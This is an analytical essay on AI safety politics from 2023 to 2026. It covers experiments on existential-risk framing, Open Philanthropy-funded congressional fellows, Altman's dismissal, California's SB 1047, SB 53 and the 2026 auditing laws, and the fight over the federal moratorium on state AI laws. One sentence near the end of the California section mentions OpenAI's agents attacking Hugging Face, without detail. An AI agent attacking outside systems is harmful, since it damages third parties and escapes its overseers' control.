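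One group read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would be consistent. In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and severity separately in the second study, and added the capability question back in the third.

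The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings, compared with reading no headlines.

| Rating | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
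| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

These significance results are corrected for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The headlines made people worry more about catastrophe without reliably making them worry less about anything else. After reading them, participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The best evidence for distraction is the 0.42 fall in the second study, which just missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study.

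*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites the experiments and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Five headlines are little exposure compared with months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but considers the effect on funding, regulation and institutional priorities unsettled.

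Institutions' actions in 2023 give some reason to doubt that they neglected present harms. President Biden's executive order covered bias, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. That August, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.1 million to DAIR and $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that attention to immediate harms hadn't decreased and had sometimes grown. These observations are weaker evidence than an experiment, because interest in all kinds of AI was rising so quickly that ethics groups could gain money and still get less than they would have otherwise.

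### Who paid the congressional fellows

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, had a more specific worry about distraction. He thought Congress had so little patience for technology that reformers might get only "one shot" at a law, which would make it very important who was advising legislators in 2023.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The three senators who led AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working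 on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

American law has allowed nonprofits to pay for such fellows since 1970. But critics told Politico that Open Philanthropy was steering Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from bias, copyright and privacy, where new rules could hurt AI companies sooner. They also thought AI licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

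Politico had good evidence that the fellows could influence legislation, but much less evidence that they had steered it the way their funder wanted. Some helped draft bills, and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI. However, the fellow in one of the three senators' offices had little to do with AI policy, and one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the law that subsidises American chip making. Politico didn't identify any provision that a fellow had added to please Open Philanthropy or an AI company.

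Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, and called the idea that the foundation was acting for profit "misguided". Moskovitz promised to give any returns from Anthropic to charity.

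But Open Philanthropy had advertised the original fellowship under its own name, offering training, mentorship and help in finding a host office. Levine explained that Horizon's future founders had run the programme as consultants, so the advertisement doesn't prove him wrong. In 2022 the foundation had also said it would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also wanted a variety of views. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, although an honest group gains very little by withholding such a figure.

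The story grew a little as other outlets repeated it. Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had found many of the fellows' jobs on Horizon's own website. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later added that Jason Matheny, chief executive of the think tank RAND, had once been on Horizon's advisory board. RAND was more clearly influential. It received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023, and Matheny told staff that October that its work had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action.

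The Effective Altruism Forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* objected to hints that the movement was extending "shadowy tendrils" into government. One commenter thought the critics had still raised a fair question about funders who seek influence inside AI companies.

The same Politico reporter soon wrote about six more AI fellows in Senate offices, in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran their programme, with about 35 per cent of the money coming from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, had called Horizon's arrangement a conflict of interest, and he said the same about this one.

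Stretton had no AI business to protect, and he objected to the practice no matter who paid for it. His objection supports the view that the safety community's own conduct created its opponents, but it also suggests that what the community did was common in Washington.

Horizon could have behaved differently. TechCongress, an older fellowship programme that began with money from LinkedIn's co-founder, had stopped taking corporate donations and relied on foundations instead. Its founder, Travis Moore, said he was wary of applicants who wanted to work only on AI. He had once needed a technology company's help to understand a bill, and wanted legislators to have somewhere else to turn. Comparing how critics treated the two programmes over the same years would test Ngo's theory better than looking at either programme's reputation alone.

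### Open models and the accelerationists

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the company can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. Safety advocates who feared that terrorists or reckless developers would obtain powerful models therefore had good reason to want limits on release. But such limits leave the most capable models with the few companies rich enough to train them, several of which had roots in the safety community.

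In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, another group of billionaire-backed organisations. He attached a licensing plan meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the plan off the public internet. RAND said this was because it wasn't finished, which is an ordinary reason, but a private plan to restrict who may develop AI is close to what a suspicious outsider would expect to find.

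Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would further entrench the dominant companies. Venkatasubramanian saw "an agenda to control the development of large language models". Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies, not smaller developers. That reply is reasonable if the threshold is high and stays there. But it doesn't help a developer who wants to publish an advanced model, because a licensing authority might require supervision or recall of the copies, which is impossible after publication.

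The accelerationists made this suspicion part of their argument. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its name parodies effective altruism. Its followers want technological progress, especially in AI, to go as fast as possible, and they regard talk of extinction as an excuse for central control.

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a similar argument to a much larger audience. He compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which sincere Baptists demanded and bootleggers profited from. He cast safety advocates as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protection from competitors as the bootleggers. The argument doesn't depend on safety advocates being insincere, so they can't rebut it by defending their intentions.

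Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had an interest in light regulation. That October he published a manifesto that named "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as enemies of progress, as well as "existential risk". Many people who worked on ethics and trust had no part in licensing or in Open Philanthropy's fellowships, and some of them had spent the year criticising the safety community. Andreessen would very probably have opposed AI regulation whatever effective altruists had done, though their conduct made his account of who was behind it more persuasive.

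The views of Raji and Venkatasubramanian are harder to explain by commercial interest alone, because they feared the same concentration of power and had no start-ups to protect. Commercial interest also didn't lead the large companies to the same position. Altman urged Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". Critics still treated licensing as a scheme to help Anthropic.

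A proposal that left open models largely alone would help separate the two explanations. It should reassure opponents who cared mainly about concentrated power, but not those who disliked any regulation. Open-model developers later fought California's SB 1047 despite amendments meant to reassure them.

The safety community could perhaps have tried harder to reach an agreement. Ben Cottier, one of McLean's interviewees, wanted it to show its opponents more empathy and seek compromises with open-source advocates, because nothing gets done once an issue is polarised. He said this before the worst fights over legislation, when compromise would presumably have been easier.

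### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI announced that its board had dismissed Altman. After a "deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid" with them and had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples and didn't claim he had been reckless about safety.

The four directors who had voted to remove him were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that Toner and McCauley had worked in effective altruism, whose reputation had collapsed the year before. LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman, one of the board's members from business, had left in March.

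With so little official explanation for Altman's firing, journalists offered their own. Columbia Journalism Review described one theory about a secret technical breakthrough, which several sources soon played down, and another about infighting centred on Toner. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI and Bankman-Fried's company both had links to effective altruism. The Daily Beast ran an article titled *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*.

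OpenAI made matters worse when its spokesman said that none of the directors were effective altruists. The Daily Beast replied that McCauley was on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that she and Toner were both on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in the same movement. A person can serve on a charity's board without sharing all its beliefs, but the denial made these public connections look like something OpenAI wanted to hide.

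Altman returned within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. In March 2024 WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board had hired, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI paid for the review, but the conclusion agrees with what the old board said at the time.

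Financial interest easily explains the employees' reaction. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and losing Altman put that sale at risk. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company. The employees and Microsoft would probably have resisted any board that dismissed a successful chief executive, whatever its members thought about the risk of extinction from AI.

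The journalists had no shares to sell, so their reaction suggests that the community's reputation affected how outsiders interpreted an event that may have had little to do with the community's beliefs. D'Angelo is a rough comparison, since he voted the same way as Toner and McCauley but wasn't known as an effective altruist, and he kept his seat. But he also took part in the talks that brought Altman back, which may be why he stayed.

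The community's behaviour at OpenAI was only partly to blame for this. Much of the reputation came from the FTX fraud, which the directors had not committed. But they were responsible for their silence. If they had published even two or three examples of what Altman had concealed, people could have discussed those instead of guessing at the directors' motives.

### What people inside the community regretted

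McLean asked his 17 interviewees about the community's mistakes. Nine said it relied too much on abstract theory and too little on evidence, and eight said it was too insular. Six thought it communicated badly, and four of those six said some advocates expressed views that were too extreme or strange. Three thought it had neglected public opinion and government for too long.

The interviewees meant several things by insularity. Two wanted more contact with universities, since safety researchers often published on their own forums without proper peer review. Two others thought computer scientists ignored what social scientists knew about norms and values. Another two disliked jargon such as "p(doom)" (a person's estimated probability of catastrophe), which could make the community sound like a cult. Ajeya Cotra thought some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had been too secretive about their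 results. Holly Elmore suspected the insularity was deliberate, because people wanted to work with others who thought like them.

The question was open-ended, so the other nine respondents didn't necessarily disagree. McLean also chose people partly because he could easily reach them, and all of them already took existential risk seriously. They can describe what the community did, but they are less reliable on why outsiders disliked it. They may even exaggerate the importance of the community's conduct, since it is the part they can change. They also disagreed about the remedy. David Krueger thought the community was too afraid of dramatic language, which he considered a good way to get attention.

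### Relations with ethics researchers since 2023

Two of the eight who complained of insularity had AI ethics in mind. Adam Gleave argued that AI safety and AI ethics share many technical problems, because training a language model not to produce abusive text is a good test of whether anyone can control what it does. People in both fields also want independent audits and safety tests before release. In the interviews, the two groups were compared to environmentalists who differ over whether they care most about birds or rising seas, but have far more in common with each other than with oil companies.

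Bristow and colleagues found much the same overlap. Both groups distrust companies' assurances, favour stronger regulation and worry that early design mistakes will be hard to undo. The DAIR reply demanded that companies disclose their training data and model designs. Safety advocates later campaigned for transparency laws, although these dealt more with safety plans and dangerous incidents. Both groups have also opposed a federal ban on state AI laws.

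There is less reason for optimism about cooperation in research. In 2025 Harding and Kirk-Giannini were still asking researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to work together more closely, and politicians to hear from both groups. Nearly all the papers in the 2026 survey did not address the divide, which suggests that few researchers have taken up this request.

Relations have probably improved somewhat among campaigners, who need allies to pass or defend a law, but there is little sign that the research communities have grown closer. Nobody seems to have measured trust between them in 2023 and again since, so fewer public quarrels could mean that they have made peace or just stopped paying attention to each other.

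## Did concessions to industry win its consent? California's AI safety bills

The AI safety community got its first real chance to pass a state law in 2024, when California's legislature took up SB 1047. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, cut the bill back before the final votes to meet objections from AI companies, investors and open-model developers. The bill is therefore a fairly direct test of whether industry drops its opposition when advocates ask for less.

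### What the first bill required

Wiener introduced the bill in February. A release from his office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (the group OpenAI would later subpoena as Encode) and Economic Security California Action. Scott Alexander collected the supporters' account in his Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*. He describes Economic Security California Action as a generic progressive nonprofit that wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who couldn't otherwise afford to train models. Someone apparently made a deal to combine this with the safety advocates' proposals in one bill, so the advocates had bargained with the left before they began bargaining with industry.

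The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write a plan, called a safety and security protocol, for testing a model and preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack. Outside auditors would check their compliance. Early versions also required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such a catastrophe, and to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state body called the Frontier Model Division. Owners of large computing clusters would have to know who their customers were and be able to cut them off, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

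Dean Ball, a policy writer then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, attacked the perjury rule in April. In Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he argued that nobody can easily guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never be misused. He thought Wiener had written the bill to satisfy "a small group of people" who regard the spread of AI as an existential risk.

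Investors complained about the process too. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), said in an interview published by the firm that founders felt "blindsided" and that legislators should have consulted them. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) acknowledged his good intentions but said the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology.

### Anthropic's terms

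On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill, but would if all the changes it wanted were made and "may or may not" if only some were. It mainly objected that the state could punish a company before any harm had occurred, for failing to meet standards that nobody yet knew how to write. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on their own Responsible Scaling Policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. They doubted that a new agency with no experience of building such models would do better.

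Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would write and publish their own safety plans, and the state would intervene mainly if they failed to follow the plans or lied about them. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued in its letter that a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent an attack by a terrorist who uses its laptop, but AI developers can train a model to refuse, so they owe the public more care.

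Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The changes match many of Anthropic's requests.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the amendments |
|---|---|
| No enforcement before harm, except over missing or false safety plans and imminent danger | Fines only for actual harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
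| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with its main powers moved to an existing agency |
| Let the quality of a safety plan count when a court judges a developer's care | Accepted |
| Remove the perjury penalty | Accepted |
| Remove a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Accepted |
| Exempt people who spend less than $10 million, or 10 per cent of the original cost if greater, on modifying a model | Exemption below $10 million |
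| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Lighter duties for contractors, but otherwise broader than Anthropic wanted |
| Remove the customer checks for cloud providers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | Rejected |

Calvin says start-ups and larger companies had also objected to the pricing rule, so that change can't be attributed to Anthropic alone. Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness. A few changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, and auditors faced binding rules and fines for knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

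Opponents thought the concessions were largely cosmetic. A hostile commentary in From the New World said Wiener had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only". That is a reasonable description, because the division's most important functions survived under a board that grew from five members to nine. But the concessions did remove the perjury penalty and the pricing rule.

On 21 August, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign it. Still, the company had moved from opposition to lukewarm approval in four weeks, after getting only part of what it had demanded. It had also told legislators exactly what it wanted, so they knew what to offer.

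### Who else moved

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Nothing suggests that the amendments brought any of them closer to supporting it. Elon Musk supported it, although he ran an AI company himself. Alexander gives much of the credit for his support to Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, who was Musk's safety adviser.

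The amendments didn't satisfy open-model developers either. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng celebrated the eventual veto with "We won!" and said open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. The $10 million exemption protected people who adapt someone else's model cheaply, but not a company like Meta that trains an expensive model and gives it away, which would still have had to take reasonable care over a product it could no longer control.

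National Democrats were a more surprising obstacle. The House Science Committee Democrats wrote to Wiener in August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "ill informed". Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a furious opinion piece, accuses Representatives Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna of repeating false claims about the bill. They had said that developers would have to follow government guidance that did not exist. According to the article, the guidance did exist, and the bill didn't require anyone to follow it. The legislators also argued that Congress should regulate AI, though it was unlikely to do so soon.

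Supporters did find new allies in Hollywood. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, and Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred of its members. According to Alexander, the union's letter to Newsom seemed to be mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, neither of which SB 1047 addressed. In a later open letter, people in the entertainment industry showed more interest in catastrophe.

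The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Opponents had published a poll with loaded wording. Asked a fairer question that people from both sides had agreed on, Californians supported the bill by 62 per cent to 25.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act alone. But he objected to choosing which models to regulate by how much they cost to train. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also said large models would face strict rules even when they performed basic tasks, because the bill didn't consider whether they were used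 in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on better evidence about where the technology was heading.

Alexander thinks nobody really holds the first objection. Opponents had feared that the bill would burden small developers, and supporters had promised that it wouldn't. He and Transformer both blame rich donors, above all the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and reportedly lobbied against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz had also hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as a lobbyist. These connections are suggestive, but neither Alexander nor Transformer has direct evidence of what changed Newsom's mind, if anything did. Conway also owned part of Anthropic, so his investments don't fully explain his position.

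The August concessions failed whether or not Newsom's stated reason for the veto was his real one. He wrote that he objected to the choice of which models to cover, and lighter penalties couldn't fix that. If he was instead obliging donors and investors, they evidently still opposed the bill after Wiener had softened it.

Alexander also tested the claim that the bill would have devastated the industry. Prediction markets had given it about a one in three chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI share prices by about a third of whatever damage investors expected. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about half a per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq. Investors plainly didn't expect a disaster, but they may still have expected ordinary costs, since a billion dollars is only a tenth of one per cent of a trillion-dollar company's value.

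### An argument about allies

After the bill's defeat, some supporters warned that the companies had rejected the mildest bill they would ever see, and that people who disliked technology would write the next one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast associated with effective altruism, asked whether people worried about extinction should join unions, actors, AI ethics researchers and campaigners against disinformation in promoting one large bill that covered all their concerns.

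Ball urged the safety community not to ally with these groups. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he conceded that "an unholy alliance" with them might well succeed. But he thought they would support anything that hurt AI, and that some of SB 1047's backers dismissed the risk the bill was meant to reduce. He feared that the safety community might become one more left-wing cause and lose the sympathy for science and technology that he admired in it. He also feared that the coalition would demand "use-based" regulation, with paperwork for every new way a business used AI. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into separate proposals on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and thought serious work on any of them would probably produce something sensible.

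Alexander was more willing to consider the alliance. He had assumed that the left would never accept people like him, and was surprised by the fair coverage in *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, two socialist magazines. (He admitted that an effective altruist wrote the *Jacobin* article.) He thought the fight had shown socialists that safety advocates weren't stooges of the AI companies. Coalitions don't require full agreement, he argued, and advocates should compare what each side offers and take the better deal. In response to Ball's offer, he said that advocates had already weakened the bill and the companies had ignored the concessions. He asked which opponents would support the next bill if it were slightly weaker.

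In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, concentrate on the bill itself and don't discuss allies. They advise supporters to say how far they would restrict AI development, and opponents to say how likely and how serious they think the harms are. They recommend that future bills keep the "trust but verify" approach, in which companies may experiment but must meet basic duties of openness and care. Kohler and Klaus note that developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, so legislators should clarify what that means. They see promise in independent audits, and blame some of the uproar on early provisions, such as the perjury penalty, that the bill arguably didn't need.

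Amodei had made much the same complaint in August, when he suggested that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters were slow to remove unnecessary burdens. Neither he nor the Carnegie writers can show that a cleaner first draft would have changed the result, but it would have given opponents one less easy target. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this "categorically false", but the claim would have been harder to make if the bill had never mentioned perjury.

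Ball could offer goodwill, but he couldn't commit Google or Andreessen Horowitz to anything. Alexander hoped a broader coalition would be stronger, but SB 1047 already had a progressive sponsor and the support of a powerful union when Newsom vetoed it.

The fight had also made it harder to find partners in the middle. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier said that support for SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" of whether someone belonged to the safety camp. Ball said on the same podcast that openness about safety plans was a good idea in general. Anyone who applied the test strictly would have counted Ball as an opponent and missed a possible supporter of the next bill.

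### The report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom recruited three experts to help develop rules for AI (*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment.

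Safety advocates had little reason to trust the choice of Li. She had argued that SB 1047's "kill switch" rule, which required developers to be able to shut a model down, would devastate the open-source community. Transformer called this false because the rule didn't cover open models outside a developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in her start-up. Alexander suggested that Newsom's search for better regulation was insincere, comparing it to O. J. Simpson's search for the real killer.

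He was too cynical. The California Governor's Office (2025) released the group's final report on 17 June, and Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes endorsed the law in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), saying it moved the state towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Wiener thanked the governor for working with him to refine the text.

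SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they apply recognised safety standards. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which also takes reports from the public. The law protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek fines for breaches, and sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute. The Hill described SB 1047 as "much stricter".

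The new bill moved through the legislature more easily. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the Senate had passed it 37–0 before the committee's July hearing. Wiener was still amending the text that month, so the unanimous vote was for an earlier version than the one Newsom signed.

Industry remained divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported it, but *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI says it never opposed the bill. Both accounts could be true, since a company can try to weaken a bill without asking legislators to reject it.

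### The auditing laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that this time OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed the bills because it feared that California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were developing.

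Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry shouldn't "grade its own homework". Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 makes an AI company hire an auditor, so the CBS headline is misleading. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 regulates the auditors, who from 2029 must register with the state before checking whether a company's systems meet Californian law. They can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible for the same matter at the company. SB 813 adds an optional state credential for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk.

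Companies have one incentive to volunteer for an audit under SB 813. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, the audit is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. According to Mondaq, courts may count it in the company's favour.

The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | No new duty |
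| Liability for catastrophe | Reasonable care, judged partly by the plan | No new rule | A voluntary audit may help in court |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Voluntary, by registered auditors |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | No new rule |
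| CalCompute | Create it | Plan it | Not included |

Within two years of the veto, California had passed laws on all three subjects that Ball wanted to separate. Alexander had asked who would accept a weaker bill, and Newsom and Li both did. Wiener wrote SB 1047's successor himself, with weaker requirements, although some supporters had predicted that an angry anti-technology bill would replace it.

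### Why the later bills met less resistance

The simplest explanation is that the bills required less of companies. Anthropic's conduct in 2024 is the best evidence for this, because the company changed its position after Wiener amended SB 1047, and little else happened in those four weeks. OpenAI's record also fits, since it opposed compulsory audits in 2024 as part of a larger bill and welcomed voluntary ones in 2026. But weaker requirements don't satisfy everyone. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the amended SB 1047, and the Business Software Alliance opposed even a voluntary scheme.

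Asking for less also left advocates without a liability rule that an AI company had been prepared to accept. In 2024 Anthropic had offered to accept liability when a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, but SB 53 contains no such rule. Amodei had warned Newsom that if the law required only openness, a company could publish a very weak plan and face little more than public disapproval.

Others would credit a better process, though it seems to have won over the governor and his advisers more than the companies, given that OpenAI and Meta were still lobbying in 2025. The experts' report gave Newsom a proposal he had requested, which would have been awkward to veto, and it turned a prominent critic into a supporter. Investors who had felt blindsided in 2024 could see the new rules coming. But Wiener had engaged with industry the first time too. He exchanged letters with Andreessen Horowitz,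 and Calvin says the August amendments followed talks with companies, academics and open-source developers.

The fight over SB 1047 probably helped as well. Large majorities of legislators had voted for the bill, and on the day Newsom vetoed it, he appointed his experts and promised that California would not abandon its responsibility. Without that bill he would have had much less reason to commission a report. It's harder to show that the companies gave way because they feared something worse. By September 2026 OpenAI also had to answer for its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, welcomed the signing and cited recent news about dangerous AI agents.

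Nobody can cleanly separate these causes after 2024, because the fight over SB 1047 led to the report, the report shaped the demands, and the same governor decided on every bill. A state that proposed an equally strict bill after an equally careful expert process would provide a better test.

Newsom may yet return to some of the rules he rejected. On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the auditing laws, he ordered officials to bring them into effect sooner. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing auditors inside AI companies and on a kill switch that the government could verify.

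## What the alliance against a federal ban on state AI laws won and cost

In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the moratorium would have displaced every state AI law that wasn't "generally applicable" and put essentially nothing in its place. A generally applicable law covers everybody, as a law against fraud does whether or not the fraudster uses AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If the Senate had kept it, California might have been unable to enforce SB 53 at all, which Newsom signed three months later.

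Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws included right-wing populists, child-safety groups, labour unions and AI safety advocates. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht calls the alliance "almost impossibly broad". He says it included both the sort of people who would have had good seats at the 2016 Democratic convention and the sort who would have edited the right-wing website Breitbart News.

These groups had to agree on very little. A union might want states to regulate automated firing, a parents' group might want rules for chatbots, and a safety advocate might want states to make companies publish their plans for preventing catastrophe. The moratorium threatened all of these laws, so each group could ask senators to vote no without endorsing the others' reasons.

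### How much the safety groups contributed

There seems to be no published estimate of how much the safety groups contributed, and it is hard to judge from the vote itself. Because 99 senators voted the same way, no single group's allies in the Senate decided the outcome, and senators often join the winning side once they know how a vote will go. Better evidence would come from the first senators who turned against the moratorium and from whoever persuaded them.

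Limited evidence suggests that the safety groups' own cause may not have been what moved most people. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in the 2025 Seismic poll. A year after the vote, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a leading safety advocacy group, tried to turn Massachusetts voters against preemption by talking about school shootings and civil rights. It would presumably have talked about runaway AI if it had thought that would work better. Safety groups may have done more by briefing congressional staff, which leaves little public trace.

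Whether safety advocates benefited from joining the alliance depends on how much they contributed to its win. If the populists, unions and child-safety groups could have won without them, joining gained them nothing to offset any harm it later did them. If their help was decisive, it made SB 53 and the state laws that followed possible.

### What the victory protected

New York and Illinois have since adopted safety laws for advanced AI that resemble California's. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. In 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

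The White House kept trying to stop state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

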